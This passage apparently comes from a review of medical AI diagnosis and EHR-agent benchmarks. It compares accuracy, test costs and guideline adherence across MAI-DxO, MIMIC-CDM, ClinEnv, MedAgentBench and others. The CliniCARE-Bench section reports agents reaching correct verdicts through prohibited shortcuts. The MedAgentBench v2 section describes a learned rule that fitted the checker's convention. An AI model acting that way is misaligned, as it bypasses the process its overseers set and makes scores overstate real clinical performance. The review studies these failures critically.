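| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
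| MAI-DxO with o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

One option dominates another if it is better on accuracy or cost and no worse on the other. The Pareto frontier consists of the options that no other option dominates. In this table, all three versions of MAI-DxO dominate o3 alone, because they cost less and get more cases right. The budgeted version also dominates GPT-4o and the physicians, so only the three versions of MAI-DxO are on the frontier.

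Which of the three to use depends on how much an additional correct diagnosis is worth, which the frontier doesn't show. Moving from the budgeted to the unconstrained version costs $2,339 more per case and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Moving from the unconstrained version to the ensemble costs about $68,000 for each one. A hospital might pay that much to find a curable cancer, but probably not to find a disease with no treatment. The 2-point gain may be due to chance, since it is only about six cases.

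The statistical tests support the savings more strongly than the accuracy gains. The unconstrained panel was not significantly more accurate than o3 alone, but its costs were significantly lower. The ensemble's gain in accuracy was significant. Across models, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models.

Nori and colleagues looked at cases where o3 alone and the panel disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any test. The patient admitted drinking it, and a toxic alcohol test supported the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795. The case shows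 that asking a question can make expensive scans unnecessary, but it was hand-picked, so it can't show how often that happens.

Part of the saving may come from telling the model that cost matters. The prompt for o3 alone told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention price, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to cost. Rerunning o3 with one sentence about price in its prompt would show how much of the saving requires a panel.

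### The comparison with physicians

The study recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They made 764 diagnoses, averaging 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The most accurate physician got 41% right.

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the main figure shows the AI systems' scores on all 304. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases, so this mismatch doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, but it does affect the cost comparison. On those cases, MAI-DxO spent $5,084 per patient, 72% more than the physicians. The physicians made one request at a time, and when MAI-DxO did the same, it still spent $3,991. The paper's claim of a 20% saving over physicians compares the budgeted version's average over 304 cases with the physicians' average over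 56.

The physicians also worked without search engines, language models or other outside help. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor would normally look things up, consult colleagues or refer the patient. They add that low scores are unsurprising because the journal picks its cases for difficulty, and that no single doctor could be expected to master them all. They leave open whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

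A peer-reviewed study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 removes one of these handicaps. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), physicians scored 36.1% with reference materials and about 22% without them, while MAI-DxO with GPT-5 scored 83.2%. The "up to four times" claim uses the lower physician score. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, gives the fairer "more than twice". Reference materials seem to help physicians considerably, but they close less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

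UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the *Science* study still didn't include the specialists or medical teams who usually handle such cases. The study did add 325 emergency patients, whose problems are closer to a generalist's daily work, from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-IV's data. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases, and the physicians scored 46.8%. The gap is smaller than on the journal cases, but still far too large to attribute to the choice of rare diseases alone.

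The reference diagnoses for the emergency cases are less certain. Libnanews' *Medizinische Diagnose* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records in the full collection and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records have a similar error rate, the judge will have marked some correct answers wrong and some wrong ones correct, for both the AI and the physicians.

### What the price leaves out

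Nori and colleagues use money partly as a stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, but price often fails to reflect them. The panel ordered the kidney-area biopsy for the woman with breathlessness in the same round as X-rays of her leg bones. SDBench charges for both tests but not for the risk of bleeding from a needle near the kidney, which might have led a more cautious doctor to look at the X-rays first.

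SDBench also charges nothing for waiting. MAI-DxO was equally accurate on the 56 cases whether it ordered tests in batches or one at a time, but ordering them one at a time cost $1,093 less. The slower method therefore scores better on SDBench, though in a hospital the patient might have to wait for each result and give blood repeatedly. Nori and colleagues reported the batched results because clinicians considered batching more realistic, even though this made their system look more expensive.

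They defend the prices as rough estimates, but the same for every agent. A ranking based on them would stay the same at a hospital that charges twice as much for everything, but it could change at one with different relative prices. Suppose one agent orders a $2,000 MRI and another orders ten blood tests at $150 each. The blood tests are $500 cheaper in total, but they would be $500 more expensive at a hospital that charges $1,000 for the MRI and the same price for blood tests. Repricing every trajectory with several hospitals' price lists would show which rankings depend on the choice of list.

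The bill also leaves out everything after the diagnosis, so a wrong answer adds nothing to it, even though the patient may then need a second work-up or receive harmful treatment. A crude correction is to divide the mean cost by accuracy. The resulting cost per correct diagnosis is about $14,900 for the physicians, $10,000 for o3 alone and $3,000 for the budgeted panel. This probably exaggerates the physicians' cost, since many would have referred the patient instead of guessing.

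Even with the emergency cases added, SDBench has no healthy patients, so it still cannot measure false positives. According to Libnanews, those cases cover patients admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis.

### Newer models and outside tests

The *Science* study also tested newer models with and without the panel. The GPT-5 and Gemini figures below come from UA.News, and the GPT-5.5 figures from Inc. Russia.

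| Model | Journal cases, alone | Journal cases, with the panel | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | not given |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | no significant gain from the panel |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 85% with or without the panel |

The choice of model matters more than the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel still scored about 10 points below GPT-5 alone. The panel again helped GPT-5 mainly by saving money, cutting about $3,000 from the $8,400 cost of a journal case.

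Microsoft's researchers say that gains naturally shrink as models approach the maximum possible accuracy. That fits GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 when working alone and gained about 15 points from the panel. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower alone because its prompt was short, in which case a better prompt might provide much of the same gain. GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, may also have recalled some of the cases.

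The panel did not clearly improve accuracy or lower costs on the emergency cases. A hospital that mostly sees emergency patients would have little reason to use it with these models.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost one-half to one-third as much as the physicians' tests. The saving probably depends on a spending limit. With GPT-5, the panel spent about $5,400 per journal case to reach 83%, well above the $2,963 physicians spent in the 2025 study. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* mentions a cheaper configuration that reached 81%. It also notes that the study did not test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, so the results don't cover the strongest models available when it appeared.

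Outside researchers have had to rebuild much of this. The Swarm Corporation's *Open MAI Dx Orchestrator* (2025) is an open-source version of the panel. *GraphDx* (2026), a competing diagnostic system, ran MAI-DxO with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3.3 in a different simulator, using the same simulated patient, test results and judge for every system. The comparison is therefore fair, but it cannot confirm Microsoft's scores on the journal cases. Independent replications of those scores are hard to find. Microsoft is now releasing SDBench, though SMARTmania says the release covers only selected journal cases.

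*CDPR* (2026) offers evidence against panels in general. It trained a single model through trial and error to choose examinations, which helped more than having several models deliberate. Deliberation also raised costs, because the models reviewed the case again in each round and tended to add confirmatory tests. MAI-DxO may avoid this through Dr. Stewardship's veto. But ordering fewer tests can also hurt performance. On the hardest of *CDPR*'s three datasets, its trained model scored 30.1%, while a larger model that tended to order more tests scored 34.2%.

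### Other benchmarks that charge for tests

Later benchmarks use different prices, so their dollar figures are not directly comparable with SDBench's. *MedAction* (2026) estimates costs from the fee schedules of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and reports results on 100 hard cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean cost per case | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 46% | $841 | 3.02 |
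| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 | 4.12 |
| MedAction's trained version of Qwen | 70% | $1,011 | 4.14 |

In this table, the trained model is more accurate and less expensive than o3-mini, although its 8-point lead in accuracy could be due to chance with only 100 cases. Compared with the untrained Qwen, it spent about $170 more per case and got 24 more cases right, or roughly $700 for each additional correct diagnosis. *MedAction* concludes that the gain did not come from ordering more expensive tests. The trained model's cumulative spending was indeed lower than the untrained model's up to the fourth turn, but it kept investigating for more turns, which made the whole work-up more expensive.

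*Safe to Stop?* (2026) studies when an agent can safely end its investigation. It uses 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain and offers 12 priced groups of tests and measurements. The agent pays for an order even when the hospital record has no result for it. The charge can therefore penalize a useful test that the hospital never ran, as can ClinEnv's count of wasted orders. *Safe to Stop?* acknowledges that its environment does not simulate alternative testing decisions, partly because most of the test results lack reliable times.

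Designers disagree about whether agents should order from a fixed menu. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that SDBench's free-form requests are harder to audit clinically, and instead offers a fixed hierarchy of evidence that lets a reviewer see exactly which options the agent declined. *GraphDx* takes the opposite approach and leaves out several rival systems because they rely on predefined lists. With a fixed menu, every agent pays the same price for the same item, and no language model has to interpret the order. However, the menu can include only what its author thought of, so it could miss a question about drinking hand sanitizer.

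*SCOPE-AD* (2026) uses a priced menu of tests for a narrow problem: deciding whether a person is cognitively normal, has mild cognitive impairment or has Alzheimer's disease. The agent starts with the person's demographic details and can buy seven kinds of evidence, from cognitive scales at $50 to two brain PET scans at $2,975 each. The whole menu costs $8,520, and the two PET scans account for 70% of that, so an agent's average cost depends mostly on how often it orders them.

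Because its 2,218 participants include people with normal cognition, *SCOPE-AD* can measure whether an agent wrongly diagnoses Alzheimer's disease in healthy people and whether it stops testing once it recognizes normal cognition, which SDBench cannot. An agent that recognizes normal cognition from the $50 scales can save thousands of dollars by ordering no further tests. *SCOPE-AD* excludes the cognitive measures that define the three groups, because an agent could otherwise buy them for $50 and read the diagnosis from them.

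## Test ordering and guideline adherence on real hospital records

An agent can keep its bill low by skipping a test that the patient needs. To detect this, an environment needs a standard for which tests and treatments each condition requires. The standard can be a clinical practice guideline, in which a panel of experts recommends how to investigate and treat a disease, or it can be what the hospital did. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used both standards to build MIMIC-CDM, an early environment based on real admissions.

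### From 2,400 admissions to an environment

MIMIC-CDM covers 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Hager and colleagues found them by diagnosis code, then checked each discharge summary to confirm that the condition was the main reason for the visit. They excluded patients whose history already named the disease, and patients with no physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging. They kept only the findings section of each radiology report, because the radiologist's conclusion often gives the diagnosis.

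The model starts with the history of the present illness. At each step it writes its reasoning and requests a physical examination, specific laboratory tests or a scan. A program looks up the request in the patient's record, using a dictionary of synonyms, and returns the result or reports that there is none. Laboratory requests always return the first value recorded, so the model sees values from before treatment but cannot follow changes over time. The episode ends when the model gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

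A second version, MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"), supplies the relevant findings all at once and requires only a diagnosis. Neither version can measure false alarms properly, because every patient has one of the four diseases.

### What the 2024 models got wrong

Hager and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and models derived from it. The MIMIC-IV data agreement barred them from sending records to outside companies, which ruled out GPT-4. The models could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, while the longest case contained 15,023. The results therefore show what failed in 2024 and provide little evidence about current models.

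Four hospital physicians, given all the findings, diagnosed 80 of the patients. Three German residents averaged 87.5% accuracy, and a senior American physician scored 92.5%. The five models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the physicians'. Three of the models could also follow the instructions for requesting information.

| | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all findings supplied | 58.8% | 67.8% | 65.1% |
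| Correct diagnosis, model requests findings | 45.5% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 98.1% | 87.7% | 63.9% |
| Recognized a low laboratory value | 26.5% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| Recognized a high laboratory value | 50.1% | 77.2% | 24.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when the models had to gather the findings themselves. Poor choices of test explain some of the drop. OASST ordered pancreatic enzymes, a basic test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of the patients with that disease, and diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly. The token limit may explain some of the rest, since a model close to the limit had to replace earlier findings with its own summaries.

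Hager and colleagues gave the models each laboratory value with its normal range and asked whether it was below, within or above the range. Two of the scores in the table are below the one-third accuracy expected from random guessing.

The treatment assessment covered only patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix for 97.5% of the appendicitis patients who had the operation. But the models rarely recommended surgery for a perforated colon or drainage of infected pancreatic tissue, so they did worst for the sickest patients. They also often failed to recommend antibiotics for appendicitis and the later colonoscopy that checks for cancer after diverticulitis.

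Small changes in how a case was presented also affected the diagnosis. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. Reordering the findings changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18.0 points, and giving it only the laboratory results instead of all the information raised that accuracy by 21.6 points. The best order and selection of findings differed between diseases, so a doctor would have to guess the diagnosis to choose the best way to present the case.

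### Newer models on patients from the same hospital

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber et al., 2026) introduces a more capable agent, MIRA, and tests it on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. MIRA questions a patient agent that answers from the documented history, and it can order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and arrange admission through 11 tools with over 85,000 options. It diagnosed patients at least as well as a group of four board-certified doctors and a second group made up mostly of residents. pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that the developers still think it is too early to use MIRA in the real world.

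The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA's underlying model was already outdated when the paper appeared. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a later version of MIRA that runs on a hospital's own servers. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this version with three newer models on 546 admissions covering 12 conditions.

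| Condition (admissions) | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis (148) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Cholecystitis (129) | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Diverticulitis (54) | 90.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| Pancreatitis (52) | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Pulmonary embolism (15) | 70.7% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Pneumonia (21) | 37.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| All 12 conditions (546) | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |

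On the four abdominal conditions, GPT-OSS-120B averages about 91% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 about 96%, compared with 55% for the best model that had to request its findings in 2024. The admissions and the agent's tools differ, so the comparison is inexact, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gain. Accuracy varies much more across conditions outside the abdomen, although some of these have very few patients.

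In the MIRA study, four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a random sample of 290 admissions. Bao and colleagues also built an agent, Decision2Care, which chooses from fixed lists of options instead of writing text. It scored 84.6% on the same mix of diseases.

Decision2Care gives every option a probability at every step, so a reviewer can see when its preferred option changed. For one patient with abdominal pain, the agent used the history alone to give cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 and pulmonary embolism 0.05, even though the patient had no gallbladder. The probability of an embolism was 0.45 after an abdominal CT and rose to 0.96 after a chest CT.

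In 2024, Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, labelled most cholecystitis patients as having "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation. This error is still common. Across five runs, 103 of Decision2Care's 144 wrong answers for cholecystitis patients were gallstones without cholecystitis. The error matters because an inflamed gallbladder usually needs prompt treatment, while gallstones without symptoms often need none.

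Twelve conditions are still a small part of emergency medicine. *MIMIC-Note-Extract (2026)* extends MIMIC-CDM's approach to 10,000 cases and 19 conditions.

### A hospital stay as a series of decisions

In MIMIC-CDM, the agent gives one diagnosis and one plan, but doctors make decisions throughout a hospital stay. For ClinEnv, Lu and colleagues divided 3,509 admissions into 9,297 stages. A language model reads the discharge summary, lists the decisions the physician made, and finds when each one occurred in the record. Each stage adds the events since the previous decision as new evidence. In a final stage, the agent gives the discharge diagnoses.

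At each stage, the doctor agent can question four information agents, all played by GPT-5.4-mini. The patient agent has the complaint and medical history, and the nurse agent has vital signs, fluid balance and the drugs given. The laboratory agent returns test results, and the history agent provides summaries of earlier admissions. The doctor agent can make one tool call per turn, for up to 60 turns, before it commits to its decisions.

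The environment then tells the agent what the hospital actually decided, and the next stage continues from that decision. This prevents one mistake from affecting later stages, but it also means that ClinEnv cannot show how an agent copes with the consequences of its own errors.

A program scores each diagnosis and procedure by how close its code is to the recorded one in the official hierarchy. For a drug, the agent earns no credit unless its action (start, stop, switch or adjust) matches the recorded one. The program then gives partial credit for how close the drug is to the recorded drug in a standard classification, regardless of whether it suits the patient. Suppose doctors had started the man with the lisinopril cough on losartan. Valsartan, a close relative, would earn 0.8. Ramipril would earn 0.3, although it belongs to the same class as lisinopril and would probably bring the cough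 back. Amlodipine, a reasonable alternative that seldom causes a cough, would earn 0.1 at most.

ClinEnv also measures how well the agent gathers evidence. A judge lists the key facts that each information agent could have provided and marks those that came out in its answers. Coverage is the share of facts obtained, averaged over the information agents. Efficiency reduces this when the doctor agent asks many questions:

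Efficiency = coverage / max(1, K/A)

where K is the number of queries and A the number of information agents available. An agent that obtains 60% of the facts from four information agents with eight queries scores 0.60/2 = 0.30. An appendix to the paper gives a different formula, coverage × N/(N + K), where N is the number of key facts. With 100 facts, the same agent would score 0.56, so readers should be cautious with the efficiency figures.

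| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions (0 to 1) | 0.306 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Diagnoses | 0.511 | 0.438 | 0.366 |
| Medications | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.101 |
| Procedures | 0.379 | 0.322 | 0.246 |
| Coverage | 0.430 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| Efficiency | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.090 |
| Turns per stage | 9.0 | 4.4 | 14.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the seven models. Llama-3.1-70B had the best medication score even though it obtained the fewest facts of the three models in the table. However, all the medication scores are so low that its lead means little. The models chose the right kind of action for 53% to 73% of medication decisions but usually missed the specific drug.

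Scores also fell as the stay went on. Excluding the final diagnosis, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 0.21 at the first stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, while its queries rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Coverage stayed near 0.45, so most of the extra queries found nothing new.

Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning, rather than access to information, limits the models in late stages, because coverage and accuracy were almost unrelated across stages (a correlation of 0.08). This conclusion seems too strong. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the key facts, and coverage, like the similar measure in AgentClinic, doesn't show whether the most important fact was among those it missed. A better test would compare these scores with scores from ClinEnv's direct mode, which supplies the evidence without the model having to ask for it.

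### Correct verdicts from faulty investigations

The auditing agents in CliniCARE-Bench search a patient's record and consult the relevant policies to answer questions such as whether staff followed a protocol. Chatrath and colleagues built 750 cases from 25 scenarios that clinicians wrote. An agent can answer yes or no, or decline to decide because data are missing or the case remains medically ambiguous. Several language models produced the reference answers, and a board of clinicians reviewed a sample to calibrate them.

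Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, which gave the reference answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. They then withdrew credit for a correct answer if the agent had taken a prohibited shortcut on the way to it. This lowered scores by 4.8 to 14.8 points and changed the ranking. In the worst-affected system, about one in five correct answers involved such a shortcut.

Every system also gave definite answers too readily, wrongly answering yes or no on undecidable cases more often than it wrongly declined to decide clear ones. Hager and colleagues had criticized the Llama 2 models for similar haste, though in diagnosing patients rather than auditing records. These results call for some caution because language models produced the reference answers and may make the same mistakes as the systems being tested.

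### Which of the 2024 failures remain

Models have largely overcome their low accuracy on common abdominal conditions, but they still gather incomplete evidence. In ClinEnv, GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the key facts held by the nurse agent but only 25% of those held by the laboratory agent. The models in DiagTrace also often failed to request a documented physical examination. Decision2Care does better, perhaps because its program prompts it with each type of test. It began with a physical examination in 95% of runs. For nine conditions, it obtained the test on which the guideline bases the diagnosis in 71% to 99% of runs.

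A repeat of the laboratory-reading test on current models is hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that at least one newer model uses the values properly. When Bao and colleagues removed the two pancreatic enzyme results from Decision2Care's input, its accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference, so the extra findings no longer seemed to distract it.

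Models may also have become less sensitive to how information is presented. Bao and colleagues reordered the options, reworded the questions and changed the record format in 14 variants, and accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. However, Decision2Care only involves picking from lists, so an agent that writes free text could still be more sensitive.

The newer evidence is hardest to interpret for treatment. ClinEnv's scores for managing patients are very low, but any departure from the hospital's choice counts as at least a partial error. By contrast, Bao and colleagues report that Decision2Care's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the hospital's own first-day care did.

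### Knowing a guideline and following it

A model can fail to follow a guideline recommendation because it never learned the recommendation or because it doesn't apply what it learned. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and, for each one, had a language model write a conversation in which a clinician applies it. In the detection task, the model under test reads the conversation and identifies the recommendation. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. A judge model then checks whether the reply is consistent with the guideline.

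The eight models detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection rate, 89.6%, but followed 50.0%. GPT-5 detected 79.5% and had the highest adherence, 63.2%. Of 6,632 recommendations where an error could cause death or severe harm within days, GPT-5 detected 86.9% and followed 61.3%.

The gap probably overstates how much knowledge the models fail to use. Detection is easier because the recommendation is already in the text, and a model could recognize advice that it would not produce on its own. The adherence task scores a single reply, so a doctor agent that sensibly asks about allergies before recommending a drug may get no credit. But the judge can also be too lenient. In one case, it accepted GPT-4o's general mention of immunotherapy as following a recommendation for a specific drug, tebentafusp. All eight models date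 from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Guidelines often set out a sequence of decisions. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the whole sequence. Its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, represents each guideline as a decision tree, with a patient case for each path through it. The model is given the guideline, so it doesn't need to have memorized it.

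A judge scores how well each of the model's steps matches each step in the guideline, from 0 to 1. A program then finds the best alignment that keeps both sequences in order and averages the mismatches along it to get the pathway cost, where lower is better. If the guideline has three steps and a model performs the first and third perfectly but skips the second, the mismatches are 0, 1 and 0, and the pathway cost is 33%.

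| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case: pathway cost | 28.4% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Full case: correct decision | 63.1% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Must ask: pathway cost | 67.4% | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| Must ask: correct decision | 23.7% | 45.4% | 28.7% |
| Must ask: completed dialogues | 74.8% | 99.2% | 78.2% |

When given the full case, GPT-5.4 followed the pathway most closely of the 16 models but made fewer correct decisions than Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct decision even though it skipped some of the guideline's steps, added unnecessary ones and reversed the order of others.

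When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 points, far more than the 11 to 13 points in MIMIC-CDM. Part of the drop occurred because the models failed to follow the dialogue format. If every incomplete dialogue counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 was correct in about 32% of the dialogues it completed (23.7/74.8), still only half its accuracy with the full case. The pathway results in the two settings are less comparable, because in the dialogue the judge compares the model's questions with the guideline's steps, and one good question may cover several steps.

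### When the recorded or recommended care is wrong

All these scores depend on the reference the agent is compared with. Doctors in Boston sometimes ordered the wrong test or forgot the right one, and an agent that made the same mistakes would score well. Scoring against guidelines can instead penalize good decisions, because guidelines describe care for a typical patient, and a good doctor departs from them when a patient is allergic to the recommended drug, is too frail for surgery or refuses it.

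Hager and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two standards. They expected basic treatments such as fluids and antibiotics wherever the guideline calls for them, but expected an operation only if the patient actually had it. They therefore didn't penalize a model for leaving out an appendectomy in the 149 appendicitis patients who didn't have one. This approach allows for exceptions the hospital recognized, but it misses operations the hospital should have performed and doesn't penalize a model for recommending unnecessary ones.

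Lu and colleagues accept that ClinEnv measures agreement with recorded care, and that a reasonable alternative may count as a miss. They argue that comparisons between models remain valid because every model is tested on the same cases. This holds only if choosing reasonable alternatives lowers every model's score by about the same amount. A model that tends to choose the same drugs as this one hospital would score higher for reasons unrelated to better medicine.

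A more demanding approach is to judge the hospital's care by the same standard as the agent's, as Bao and colleagues did with first-day drug orders. If the agent follows guidelines more often than the hospital does, a score based on agreement with the hospital would penalize some of the agent's better decisions. But the hospital's doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for departing from a guideline, so clinicians would need to review the disagreements to decide who was right.

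MEGA-CDP avoids the problem by writing each patient to fit one path through a guideline, so only one decision is correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these paths don't cover every acceptable approach, and real patients seldom fit a single path so neatly. CliniCARE-Bench goes furthest in allowing for uncertainty, because an agent can earn full credit for concluding that a case is medically ambiguous.

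Guidelines distinguish between firm and tentative advice. Tan and colleagues recorded the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it. Reporting adherence to strong recommendations separately would show how often a model fails to follow advice that has few legitimate exceptions.

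## Tasks inside a simulated electronic health record

Tests based on guidelines and hospital records measure whether an agent makes the right decision. Carrying out that decision in the record system means finding the right result, working out the dose and entering the order for the right patient. Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested this work by giving an agent access to a simulated EHR and an instruction of the kind a clinician might leave for an assistant.

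### One task, request by request

Most of these benchmarks use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records that the major EHR vendors support. FHIR divides a record into entries called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and an order for a test or referral is a ServiceRequest. A program sends the server a GET request to read resources and a POST request to create one.

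Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, include a task that shows how this works. The agent has to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium and a repeat blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. The instructions call for 10 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for doses of salts) for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5. Suppose the patient's latest level is 3.2:

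1. The agent sends `GET Observation` with the patient's number and "K", the record system's code for potassium.
2. The server returns the matching results, each with a value, a unit and a time. The agent picks the latest, 3.2.
3. It calculates the dose: (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq.
4. It sends `POST MedicationRequest` with the patient's number, the drug code, the dose and the route, which is by mouth.
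5. It sends `POST ServiceRequest` for a potassium test at 8 a.m. the next day.
6. It reports that it has finished.

### MedAgentBench and its successor

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks built from ten templates, and its server holds the records of 100 patients. Half of the tasks only involve reading the record, for example to average recent blood glucose readings. The other half can also require the agent to place an order or add an entry. A program checks the agent's answer or order against the correct one, and the agent has one attempt at each task.

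The best of the 12 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.7% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85.3% of the reading tasks but only 54.0% of the writing tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on writing tasks (71.3%) than on reading tasks (52.7%). Reading and writing scores are hard to compare because some writing tasks require no action. For example, a patient with normal potassium needs no order, so an agent that seldom writes anything can still pass some of these tasks.

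MedAgentBench checks the contents of each POST request but doesn't send the request to the server, so the record never changes. The score therefore shows whether the agent wrote a suitable order, but not whether a record system would have accepted it.

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91.0% on the same tasks with an agent built on GPT-4.1. They replaced hand-written web requests with ready-made tools, added a calculator, and told the agent to plan before acting. Because they also used a different model, the comparison doesn't show how much the tools helped. They designed the changes around common failures on this benchmark, so 91.0% is a generous estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks.

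They then gave the agent a memory. After a failure, a language model used the instruction, the agent's output and the checker's verdict to write a short rule for the agent's prompt. This raised the score to 98.0%, but the rules came from failures on the same ten templates, and at least one of them reflected a convention of the checker. The template for that rule calls for an HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last one is over a year old, but doesn't cover patients who have never had one. The new rule was to treat a missing result as an old one.

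A fairer figure is 88.7%, the agent's score on 300 new tasks that the researcher running the test had not seen beforehand. These also came from only ten templates, so misunderstanding one template could lower the score by up to 10 points. MedAgentBench scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. An agent built on a 2025 model already scores about 90%, so the original tasks probably can't distinguish very well between newer models.

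### Longer tasks with orders that reach the record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 harder tasks adapted from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist answers from the patient's record. The agent has to search the record, decide on a plan, place orders and write a note, which takes about 27 tool calls on average. A program then checks whether the right orders are stored on the server, and language models help grade the reasoning and the notes.

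GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks in a single run, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of the tasks in all three of its runs, about another 29% in some runs but not others, and the rest in none. Tasks that an agent fails only some of the time are harder for a hospital to plan around than tasks it always fails.

Each task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent must pass them all. An agent that passed 89% of checkpoints, with its errors spread at random, would complete only about 46% of the tasks (0.89^6.7). Half of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, and Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. However, they report each type of checkpoint's share of the failures, not its failure rate, so reasoning may account for the most failures simply because more checkpoints test it.

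*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 2,931 clinical questions that require reading FHIR records but not writing to them. Agents had trouble both retrieving the right resources and reasoning about them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that use tools and a medical record to help the patient instead of the clinician.

### HealthAgentBench

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, has 75 tasks that use images as well as records and documents. The agent works by typing commands in a terminal, where it can query databases, write programs and crop images. It can't access the web or the correct answers. It submits its answer as a file, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can place orders.

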